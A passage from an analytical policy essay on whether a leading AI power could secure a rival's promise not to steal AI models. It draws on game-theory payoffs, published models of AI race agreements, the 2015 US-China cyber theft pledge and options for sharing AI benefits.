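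Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would comply with an agreement that nobody can enforce. But this penalty is weak, because a state can lose its reputation for keeping promises only if it has made one. A trailing state that expects to be tempted to steal can protect its reputation by not signing.

The leader could also offer something that the trailing state values more than the leader does. If the leader gives up half a unit of value for each unit the trailing state receives, it could provide 16 units before reaching its limit of 8. The trailing state could get its 10.2 while the leader gives up about 5.1.

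Better detection would lower the required payment only a little. Even if the leader caught every theft within the year, the trailing state would still need a payment of 9.1, because detection reduces only the part of the payment that keeps that state from cheating. Poor detection has a much larger effect, and the payment would rise to 19.1 if the yearly chance of catching a thief fell from 50 percent to 10 percent. The leader therefore needs reasonably good detection for a paid deal, but perfect detection would not save a deal that is otherwise too expensive.

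Patience can make a paid deal possible, although it cannot make a bare promise hold. If both states put a weight of 0.97 on next year, the trailing state needs at least 8.6 and the leading state will pay up to 8.7. That leaves just enough room for a deal, but it requires governments to care almost as much about next year as about this one. Oye suggests that political leaders in their last term are likely to care less about the future than those who expect to stay in office.

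### Two states with equally good secrets

Now suppose that both states gain 5 a year by stealing and lose 8 to the other's spies. Mutual theft leaves each of them worse off by 3 a year, so they face a true prisoner's dilemma. The premium for honesty is about 1.1, less than the 3 that each gains when the theft stops. The formula gives a payment of −1.9, so no payment is necessary, even if these numbers are somewhat off.

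Between equals, whether the promise holds depends on the states' patience (d) and their chance of detecting theft. With d at 0.9, it holds if each state has at least a 19 percent chance of catching the other's theft in a given year. If the chance is 50 percent, it holds for any d above about 0.77. Better monitoring could therefore lead equals to keep a promise they would otherwise break. In the lopsided case, the trailing state would steal even if the leader were certain to catch it.

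### What the example leaves out

The example treats security as fixed, but a leading state can make theft harder without anyone's consent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think AI may help developers improve their cybersecurity enough to prevent attacks reliably. But Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think sophisticated states may be able to steal critical data even from a developer with stringent security.

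Better security reduces the trailing state's gain from theft (G), but it also reduces the leader's loss (L) and therefore what the leader will pay. Suppose security stops half of the theft in the failed deal, so that G and L both fall to 5. The trailing state now needs a payment of 4.1, but the leader will pay only 3.5, so there is still no deal. If security stops 80 percent of the theft, a small payment is enough. At 85 percent a bare promise holds, but the leader is then losing only 1.5 a year and has already stopped most of the theft that it wanted the promise to prevent.

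Katzke and Futerman also point to a danger in stopping theft. If America tried to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, its adversaries might keep pace through espionage. If their espionage failed, they might come to fear the project enough to attack it. A government with this fear values stolen technology partly as protection against a rival's sudden advantage. That raises its G, and money may be a poor substitute for that protection.

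The example assumes the same payoffs every year, but real payoffs would change. Oye compares a surprise attack to a game played only once, because the attack changes what both sides can do afterwards. Stealing a model that greatly speeds up AI research might be similar. If the thief expects to get so far ahead that the victim can no longer retaliate, the threat to end the deal no longer deters the theft.

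A single detected theft also ends the deal forever, which makes the threat as strong as possible. Real governments might prefer to renegotiate, and a thief who expects that has less to fear. Governments might also disagree about what counts as cheating, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the terms of détente in Oye's account. Distillation could cause a similar dispute if the leader canceled the deal over it and Beijing did not consider it theft.

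Each state in the example is a single decision-maker, but Oye warns that factions and bureaucracies can stop a government from retaliating in kind when the other side cheats. The leader in the example can also punish cheating without hurting itself, whereas real sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them, so a trailing state might doubt that the penalty would last.

The example's largest omission is a danger that both states share. The trailing state would value stolen AI models less if it believed they could speed up a race toward disaster. Such a danger is central to most published models of AI agreements.

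### How published models of AI agreements differ

Those models mostly concern agreements to slow or pause AI development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two identical countries that each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. The countries are more likely to speed up when the advantage of finishing first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race.

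Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the fastest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. In his analysis, repeated play worsens the prospects for cooperation, which is a reason to doubt that rivals who meet often enough will learn to cooperate. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike also worsen the prospects. They improve only when he adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

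Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure the other would. They think the risk of war or loss of control outweighs the benefit of winning. If they are right, trust and monitoring could be enough for an agreement to pause. A no-theft commitment is harder because a trailing state can gain by stealing even if it is sure the leader won't steal.

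Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyze agreements that would use special AI chips to verify compliance. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state keeps the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

where U(W) is the value of winning safely, P(doom) the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) the chance that a state which defects first goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent.

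Aarne and Petrie also ask whether states with unequal starting points would join an agreement. The leader might refuse because it has a good chance of winning without one, and they suggest that the laggard could then offer it concessions. With theft, the leader has to offer the concessions, because an agreement to stop stealing mostly burdens the trailing state, whereas an agreement to stop racing requires the leader to give up its likely victory. The two agreements might therefore be easier to negotiate together than separately, since each side would have something to concede.

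*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest published parallel to a lopsided theft contest. It models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose once between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Under some conditions, which the paper calls "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

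The formulas from Roussel and colleagues can show how strong this temptation is. Suppose the winner gets everything, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. (These values assume the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they illustrate.) If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. It prefers to pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The frontrunner will pause even against a racing laggard once that ratio reaches about 1.4, so between 1.4 and 3.6 the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

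Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two competing firms, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The risk of disaster grows as the better firm's technology moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. When that risk is high enough, the firms can sustain a strategy of restraint in which the firm that is behind always races and only the leader waits. Both hold back only once they are level. Fudenberg and Koh also find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

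*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a cost of monitoring, which the theft example leaves out. It models a mutual pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. It assumes that both have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, so each is tempted to restart its program in secret. The agreement can work only if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either state gains by cooperating. In the paper's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program needs less and less time to overtake the paused leader. Monitoring has to become more intensive, and after month 18.9 it is no longer worth its cost.

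Gan's agreement also ends sooner when one side would do better in a race. In his main example, each side expects half the control over the future if the pause collapses into a race. If the leader would get 60 percent instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

Equal capability makes the promise in the theft example easier to keep, but it makes Gan's agreement harder to keep. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring a follower that needs 12 months. Gan measures how quickly a cheat could overtake its rival, and similar states can overtake each other quickly. In the theft example, similar states have similar amounts to lose, so both have a reason to want the promise.

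## What made China sign the 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft?

In the invented example, a large enough penalty for theft made payment unnecessary. The closest real test came in 2015, when the United States threatened to sanction Chinese companies. Within weeks, President Xi Jinping made the pledge that the United States had wanted for years, with no announced payment in return.

Xi and President Barack Obama announced the promise in Washington on September 25. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), they agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets or other intellectual property by hacking with the aim of giving companies or industries a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold high-level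 talks twice a year and set up a hotline. They created no body to judge whether either had broken the promise.

The pledge placed nearly all of its burden on China. Obama told reporters that the American government did not spy for commercial gain (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015), so the United States gave up nothing it admitted to doing. Both countries remained free to steal each other's military and political secrets.

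### The pressure before the summit

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report that traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). American officials had long complained to China in private, and the report gave them public support for a confrontation. They lost much of that support a few months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about American spying.

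In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial cyber espionage. The officers were unlikely ever to stand trial. The indictment at first reduced cooperation, because China responded by suspending the cybersecurity talks that the two governments had begun the year before.

Obama signed an order on April 1, 2015, that let the government freeze the property of people and organizations behind serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. Two months later Americans learned that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, and taken data on about 22 million people. American officials suspected China but treated the break-in as ordinary espionage. Segal recalls in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments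 of 2015* that the director of national intelligence said he "kind of salutes" the hackers.

At the end of August, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that the Obama administration was considering "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals, and might decide within two weeks. Xi's first state visit to Washington was less than a month away. He sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, who reached "substantial agreement" with American officials after an all-night meeting. The administration then put the sanctions on hold but kept them available for later, according to another story in Fortune (2015). On September 16, Obama kept up the pressure by publicly calling the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

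### What Chinese experts wanted in return

Four months before the summit, three RAND researchers went to Beijing to find out what China would accept in exchange for restraint. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016) reports on their interviews with more than 30 academics, think-tank analysts, military officers and government officials, almost none of whom could name anything specific and substantial that China wanted.

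Some interviewees wanted the United States to trust China more or stop criticizing it. Others wanted Washington to suppress websites hostile to the Communist Party, which the US Constitution would not allow. A few made more practical requests, such as an end to American funding for tools that get around internet censorship, access to the American market for the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, or fewer limits on technology transfer. Harold and colleagues thought that most of these requests were speculative, unrealistic or of little importance to China.

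They also expected China to ask for less American spying, since Snowden's documents had shown how far the National Security Agency had got into Chinese networks. The interviewees showed little interest in such a trade. Many felt the United States should make the concessions because it was stronger in cyberspace. China mostly wanted the Americans to stop raising the subject. One specialist on US-China relations said cyberspace was among Washington's top five concerns but probably not among Beijing's top ten.

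The interviewees were more receptive to another proposal, that neither country attack or spy on the other's critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Both countries would be harmed by attacks on their grids. The difficulty was verification, because the Chinese believed that the United States could catch them cheating but that they could not catch the United States. Harold and colleagues suggested that a neutral body identify attackers, or that the United States help China learn to identify them itself.

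Harold and colleagues doubted that any side payments could make a deal to end commercial theft benefit both countries. They could imagine a future in which both would be better off without the theft, because each would spend less on defending its networks and earn more from its inventions. Until then, they thought, the United States would have to confront China and withdraw its goodwill if the theft continued. A break in relations would hurt the United States too, so the result would depend on which country needed the other more.

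The interviews do not support so strong a conclusion. It holds only if American victims lost no more than China gained, and some estimates of American losses were enormous. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, put them at $300 billion a year, although the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated about a tenth of that. The interviewees may also have been unwilling to go beyond official policy on a sensitive subject, and officials cannot easily say what they would want in return for stopping something their government denies doing.

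China had requests outside cyberspace. When Xi announced the pledge at a news conference, he said that trade would benefit if the United States recognized China as a market economy and eased export controls on civilian high technology. He did not offer the pledge in exchange for either. But a negotiator looking for something to offer China might have done better to start with these requests than with cybersecurity policy, and Harold and colleagues themselves concluded that a robust deal would have to be linked to the wider U.S.-China relationship.

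### When the hacking fell

The most detailed public figures on Chinese hacking in these years come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had acquired Mandiant. The report covers 72 groups FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye identified 262 successful break-ins by these groups, 182 of them into American networks.

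FireEye's chart gives the number of break-ins active in each month. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, reads it as a drop from between 60 and 70 a month in 2014 to under 10 since the fall of 2015. The monthly counts must include long break-ins once for each month they were active, because five months at 60 would already exceed the total of 262 break-ins. Some of the decline may therefore have come from victims finding and removing hackers already inside their networks, as well as from hackers starting fewer new operations.

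The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw another drop shortly before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity at the summit.

Break-ins continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, thirteen groups got into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, for instance, three groups entered the networks of four companies that make semiconductors or chemicals for them, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files about navigation software at an American technology company. Even if FireEye had seen those files leave the network, it could not have told whether the theft broke the pledge, because such software has both military and commercial uses and the pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage.

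FireEye's figures are limited because the company mainly sees its own customers' networks and cannot count hackers whom nobody detects. It also attributed part of the decline to public exposure, an explanation that makes its own Mandiant report look effective.

*2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the pledge more credit. Chua compared FireEye's figures with other sources, including Hackmageddon, a website that logs cyberattacks, and concluded that the pledge was probably not a turning point but did a lot to speed up the decline. That is possible, but the pledge's effect is hard to separate from the effect of whatever had already caused a year of decline.

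### Sanctions, reform, stealth or disappointing loot

Fear of sanctions explains the signature better than it explains the decline in hacking. Harold and colleagues, who had not expected the pledge, added a postscript about why China might have made it. China's stock market had slumped that summer, its economy depended more on exports to the United States than the American economy did on exports to China, and Xi needed his state visit to go well. The sanctions threat was well timed, and Meng's sudden trip to Washington suggests that Beijing took it seriously.

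China also gave up little by signing. It had never admitted to commercial theft, so promising not to do it involved no confession, and the government could still deny whatever its hackers did next. After the summit, a few Chinese contacts seemed to believe that the pledge had given China some time. They could argue that Washington had no grounds for accusing China of breaking the pledge until it found a theft that had begun after September 25.

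The sanctions threat cannot have caused a decline that began a year earlier. The indictment of the five officers might have, since it came in May 2014, just before the decline began. FireEye thinks Beijing probably took the indictment more seriously than American skeptics did. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had been skeptical of the pledge, doubts that the indictment worked by frightening China, because the penalties the United States had imposed or threatened were not very large. He thinks it gave Xi useful information about what parts of his own government were doing.

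Xi had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. After taking power in late 2012, he began an anti-corruption campaign, and in February 2014 he put himself in charge of a new central group on internet security. An article in The Strategist, a website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggests that China's leaders may not have known how much hacking was going on or how easily the hackers could be caught. Some PLA units may have been moonlighting for their own profit. If so, Xi and Obama both wanted them to stop. Harold and colleagues similarly suggest that the pledge gave Beijing more authority over freelance hackers, much as a 2014 climate deal with the United States had helped it press provincial governments over pollution.

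The dates only partly support this explanation. The anti-corruption campaign and the new central group came before the decline, but Xi did not reorganize the military's cyber forces until December 31, 2015, after most of the decline had happened.

Theft may also have fallen by less than FireEye's figures suggest. Unnamed officials told The Washington Post that the indictment had moved much of the hacking from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service. The ministry's hackers may have been harder to detect. Segal reports that Bill Evanina, the top American counterintelligence official, said in late 2015 that there was "no indication" from American companies that anything had changed.

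FireEye found some signs of adaptation but no coordinated switch to stealthier methods. One group replaced many of its tools after researchers exposed its favorite one. Another stopped breaking into American organizations but kept using American servers, and went on to hack organizations in Taiwan, India and Japan. American companies benefited, though the hackers may have been stealing as much as before.

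Finally, the stolen material may not have been worth much. Harold and colleagues note that the five officers were accused mostly of taking confidential business information, and very little intellectual property. They compare China to a cook who steals a good cookbook and finds that becoming a great chef takes more than that. East German industry had a similar problem when it received documents its engineers could not use. If China was getting little from its hackers, a modest threat could have made the theft not worth the trouble.

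China later made the same promise to countries that put much less pressure on it. It signed a similar agreement with Britain soon after the summit, and in November 2015 it accepted the rule with the rest of the Group of 20. In April 2017 it made a parallel commitment to Australia, as The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) recounts. Neither Britain nor Australia is known to have threatened anything like the American sanctions. This suggests that China either expected to give up little by keeping the promise or did not intend to keep it.

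Exposure and Xi's campaign to control his own officials probably started the decline in theft, and the threat of sanctions probably explains why China signed when it did. The evidence is too thin to say how much each cause contributed, or how much of the theft was only better hidden.

### What American officials found in 2018

By 2018 the US government was again accusing China of commercial cyber theft. In March the Trump administration published the findings of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices. The investigation concluded that China was still stealing from American companies' networks. The Strategist questioned how well the findings supported this charge for the years after 2015.

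The U.S. National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (July 2018) found that Chinese activity was continuing "at lower volumes" than before the September 2015 pledge. Most of the detected operations against private industry targeted defense contractors, or technology and communications firms whose products support networks worldwide.

A theft from a defense contractor may not break the pledge if its purpose is to help the Chinese military. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center used a legal definition of economic espionage that covers any unauthorized taking of trade secrets, whoever benefits. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* points out such differences in definition and criticizes a news story that presented the center's findings as evidence of a growing threat.

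Fewer intrusions do not necessarily mean less theft, however. In 2017 the hacking group APT10 attacked companies that run other businesses' computer systems, and used that access to reach engineering, telecommunications and aerospace firms. One such break-in can open the networks of many clients.

In the case closest to the pledge's wording, American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals in 2017 with hacking finance, engineering and technology companies and stealing trade secrets. The alleged crimes began in 2011 and continued until May 2017, well after the summit. To prove a breach, the United States would also have to show that the Chinese government had ordered the thefts or knowingly supported them.

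These findings fit continued theft at a lower detected level better than a complete stop and restart. But China's reasons for restraint had weakened. In September 2015 it could avoid a specific penalty, and save an important summit, by making a promise before Xi arrived. By 2018 the summit was over and the United States was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. The tariffs rested on the Section 301 findings, which also covered complaints about forced technology transfer, licensing and investment. China could not have removed the tariffs just by ending cyber theft, so they gave it no reason to stop.

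### A penalty in place of a payment

The 2015 case is fairly good evidence that a penalty can make a trailing state sign a no-theft promise. China could not escape the threat by refusing to sign, because the sanctions order applied to thieves from any country, whatever their government had promised. Harold and colleagues found no sign of an American concession, although Goldsmith had wondered whether there was a secret one, such as an end to American efforts to get around China's internet censorship. Xi did get a successful state visit, so in a sense the United States was threatening to withhold something China wanted as well as to impose sanctions, and the distinction between a penalty and a reward was not entirely clear.

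The evidence that the threat of sanctions reduced theft is much weaker. Most of the decline came before anyone threatened sanctions, and the administration put them on hold after the talks with Meng, before it could check whether China's behavior had changed. Obama recognized the problem at the news conference, where he asked, "are words followed by actions?" and said that sanctions remained available. But China had already received the immediate benefit of signing. To deter theft, the United States would have to keep the threat credible for years after the pledge and withdraw it only if the theft stopped.

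Stolen AI technology could also be far more valuable than the business documents in the 2014 indictment. A government that might save months of work by taking a rival's model would need a larger reward, or the fear of a larger penalty, to refrain. The United States would struggle more to threaten a larger penalty convincingly, since severe sanctions on China would also hurt American companies and consumers. In February 2015 a Chinese participant in unofficial talks remarked that the United States was the only country that others could not effectively sanction. The credibility of the 2026 sanctions threats depends partly on how much of that advantage remains.

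## Could access and shared benefits pay for restraint?

The alternative to a penalty is to give the trailing state something valuable and take it away if the theft resumes. Such proposals usually involve AI itself and are called benefit-sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and profits. That paper and *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) are mainly about low- and middle-income countries. Dennis and colleagues discuss rival states only briefly, imagining a United States with an extremely dominant lead that offers its competitors restricted benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. They expect this to be harder, politically and for security, than sharing with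 other countries.

A good incentive for restraint is worth more to the trailing state than the leader loses by providing it, which widens the range of deals both would accept. The leader must also be able to withdraw it, and it must not help the trailing state catch up so much that the leader would rather tolerate the theft. The options below run roughly from least to most revealing. The ratings are judgments about a rich and capable trailing state such as China.

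| Payment | Worth to the trailing state | Cost to the leader | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it help with theft or catching up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Low | The sum paid, plus political opposition | Future installments only | Slightly |
| Hosted access | Moderate | Low | Yes, at once | Yes, it supplies outputs for distillation |
| Remote computing | High | Moderate | Yes, at once | Yes, but the provider can watch for misuse |
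| Chips | High | High | Not after delivery | Yes, they can run stolen models |
| Safety and security methods | Low to moderate | Low | Not once taught | A little, since some also improve models |
| Older models and methods | Depends on the delay | Depends on the delay | Future releases only | Yes, directly |
| Joint laboratory | Very high | Most of its lead | Only by leaving, and staff keep what they learned | Yes, that is its purpose |

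### Money and hosted access

Sharing benefits as money would not reveal any technology. Dennis and colleagues think recipients may prefer money to goods of the same value because they can spend it on anything. But China already has money, and it cannot buy the most advanced American chips because Washington bans their sale. American voters would also be an obstacle. In 2023, only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid. Taxpayers are presumably even less willing to pay a rival they suspect of theft.

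A large enough sum might still interest a government that expects to lose the race. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, for example a noticeable fraction of world output. A share for China would be a kind of insurance against losing. But the money would be owed only after American companies had won, when China would have the least power to collect it.

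Hosted access would be a much smaller concession. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China off their lists of countries where people could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The US government could encourage them to lift these restrictions. Chinese customers would pay for what they used, and the companies could cut them off at any time.

That last feature also makes the access less valuable. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country that relied on a foreign model for its economy and public services could have to adopt whatever policies the supplier's government demanded. The threat of losing access would give China a reason to keep its promise only if China depended on that access, which Beijing would try to avoid. China's armed forces and intelligence agencies would also be unwise to put their plans on an American company's servers.

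Hosted access also supplies the answers that distillation requires. The owner could limit each customer's queries, but strict limits would also make the access less useful to honest customers. On the other hand, a company with an account in its own name is easier to watch than one hiding behind false accounts, and it could lose its access if caught. Hosted access still seems more likely to increase distillation than to reduce it, because the companies with the most to gain from copying would be among the biggest customers.

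The leader could instead leave distillation out of the ban and ask China only to stop stealing weights and unpublished methods. The United States has struggled to prevent distillation anyway, and the two governments would not have to agree on whether it is theft. If Toner is right that other factors matter at least as much to Chinese progress, the United States might lose fairly little by this concession. But making it would be politically hard for Washington after a year in which distillation was its main complaint.

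### Chips and remote computing

Computing power is more flexible than access to a particular model, because a developer can use it to train new models, adapt existing ones or run them. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between chips, which the recipient keeps, and cloud computing, which the supplier can adjust or withdraw. A cloud provider could check what kinds of work its customers are running to make sure nobody is training a forbidden model. Chips might eventually carry built-in controls, but these need much more research.

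If the leader offers chips in exchange for a promise not to steal, the trailing state could use them to run copies of a stolen model. The chips therefore increase what it could gain by stealing, so the leader would have to offer more to secure the promise. Offering remote computing has less of this effect, because a thief would have to load the stolen model onto someone else's machines, where the owner might notice.

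Chips are also scarce, so any that go to China are unavailable to American developers. Dennis and colleagues note that moving resources away from leading developers could slow progress at the frontier. Software can be copied for free, which is one reason to look for ways to reward restraint with knowledge instead.

### Help with safety

The leader benefits from giving away some knowledge. The United States shares data about objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, because a satellite collision can endanger every country's satellites. Dennis and colleagues cite this as a case in which the shared benefit outweighs the sensitivity of the data, even though the governments have little trust in each other.

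Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety transfers, *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, examines when a state can give a rival this kind of help. One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. American officials let the Soviet Union learn about the idea in the early 1960s, but in the 1990s they turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks. Ding attributes the difference largely to complexity. A government can describe a simple safeguard in a speech or a document, but sharing a complicated one requires long, detailed contact between engineers, who may reveal how their own weapons work.

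By this reasoning, an American developer could safely send China a written procedure for guarding model weights, or a description of an accident and how to avoid repeating it. Helping a Chinese laboratory make a specific safeguard work on a frontier model would reveal much more. Some safety methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, helps developers stop a model from giving harmful answers and also makes it better at following ordinary instructions.

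Offering safety help in exchange for restraint has another weakness. The United States would suffer from a serious Chinese AI accident, so it has reasons to help prevent one whether or not China steals. A threat to withhold the help would not be very believable, and China might expect to get the help even if it steals. Safety cooperation could still build goodwill, but such cooperation is fragile. The two countries jointly opened a center for nuclear security outside Beijing around 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, strategic competition had derailed official cooperation on nuclear security by July 2026, and only experts were still meeting.

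### Older models and methods

A leader could also share the technology itself after a delay. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. They suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. The laggard then doesn't have to repeat the leader's work, and it avoids the leader's mistakes because the leader has already tested what it shares. They also think such a deal could be more credible than cash payments, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing.

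These deals do not require either side to monitor the other perfectly, but they do depend on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If early advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far behind to stay out of the race. If early advances are valuable and the prize for finishing first is large, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases, sharing works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

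A no-theft promise gives the leader less than Stafford and Trager's bargain, because the trailing state keeps developing the same technology and only stops stealing it. An example with invented numbers shows how much the leader might have to share. Suppose a trailing state would be six months behind without theft and is three months behind on average with it. Models shared after a six-month delay would be useless to it, because it would have equivalent ones by then. Models shared after four months would help, but stealing would help more. Shared models alone would replace what theft provided only if the delay were about three months or less.

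The leader would then have the same three-month lead it had while its rival was stealing, but it could choose what to share, leaving out a model's training in hacking or biology, for instance. It could also spend less on guarding its secrets. The trailing state would gain less from further theft, because a stolen copy of the newest model would put it three months ahead of what it could get legally, compared with six before the deal.

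These benefits might not be enough. Three months is an average, and a state that received the leader's methods as well as its models could build on both and catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite other modeling work in which sharing technology narrows the gap and encourages a laggard to join the race. China is already in the race, so the danger is that sharing would improve its chances of winning. A leader that cared mainly about its lead would probably prefer to spend more on security.

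### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China merge two of their best developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory, perhaps called OpenSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, so that it could hire the best researchers from each country and acquire the world's largest stock of computing power. It would build one base model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running AI about equally, because a state that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model as its rival would still be at that rival's mercy.

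Goldstein and Salib share Katzke and Futerman's worry that a state falling behind in the race might attack the leader. They argue that disarming would mean giving up too much, because the same general models that could win wars could also cure diseases and create enormous wealth. Nuclear disarmament, by contrast, frees money for other things. The leader could instead let its rival catch up with almost no loss to itself, because one country's use of a model does not prevent another from using it.

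A promise to share models would not solve the problem by itself, since each country could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory, OpenSeek, the best in the world, so that both countries would know they had access to the frontier. Leaks between its American and Chinese researchers would be welcome, whereas Silicon Valley companies worry about secrets leaking at house parties. The laboratory could also take more care over safety, because neither country would fear falling behind.

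This would remove the reason to steal from OpenSeek, but each government could still worry that the other had a better laboratory hidden elsewhere, run by well-trained staff who had returned from OpenSeek. Private companies are a more obvious difficulty. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. If any of them overtook OpenSeek, the other country would again have something to steal. The governments could prevent this only by holding back their own companies or absorbing them.

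The proposal would also require far more of the leader. The United States would give up most of its commercial lead, as well as its advantage in chips, although Goldstein and Salib say that it would lose only a chance to rule the world. If the partnership failed, it could not take back what Chinese researchers had learned. Bessent's remark that American laboratories need to keep their lead suggests that Washington would not welcome the idea. A joint laboratory makes sense if the alternative is a serious risk of war or of losing control of AI, but it is excessive if the aim is only to stop theft.

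### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty bought

The best-known exchange of technology for restraint is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. They must also let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their peaceful nuclear material (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

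These states wanted something in return for a promise that the nuclear powers did not have to make. Countries such as West Germany and Japan had their own nuclear industries and feared the treaty would put them at a commercial disadvantage. Article IV therefore recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

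Stafford and Trager think the exchange worked fairly well. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, and civilian assistance seems to have helped persuade Egypt and Ukraine to do without them. They acknowledge that other things contributed, including nuclear powers' protection of their allies.

The objection is that civilian help also teaches a country much of what it needs to build a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the odds. Fuhrmann's later book, *Atomic Assistance*, covers cases such as American aid to Iran before 1979 and French, Italian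 and Brazilian exports to Iraq, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. The suppliers were trying to win friends, weaken rivals or secure oil, and unintentionally helped spread weapons technology.

These correlations may partly reflect which countries ask for help. A government that is already thinking about a bomb has an extra reason to want a reactor. Matthew Kroenig, one of the scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), finds in his own research that the main danger comes from a narrower kind of assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or separating plutonium, which gives a country the material for a bomb. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues that an energy program makes a country more capable but also has political effects that work against proliferation, because it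 draws foreign attention and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

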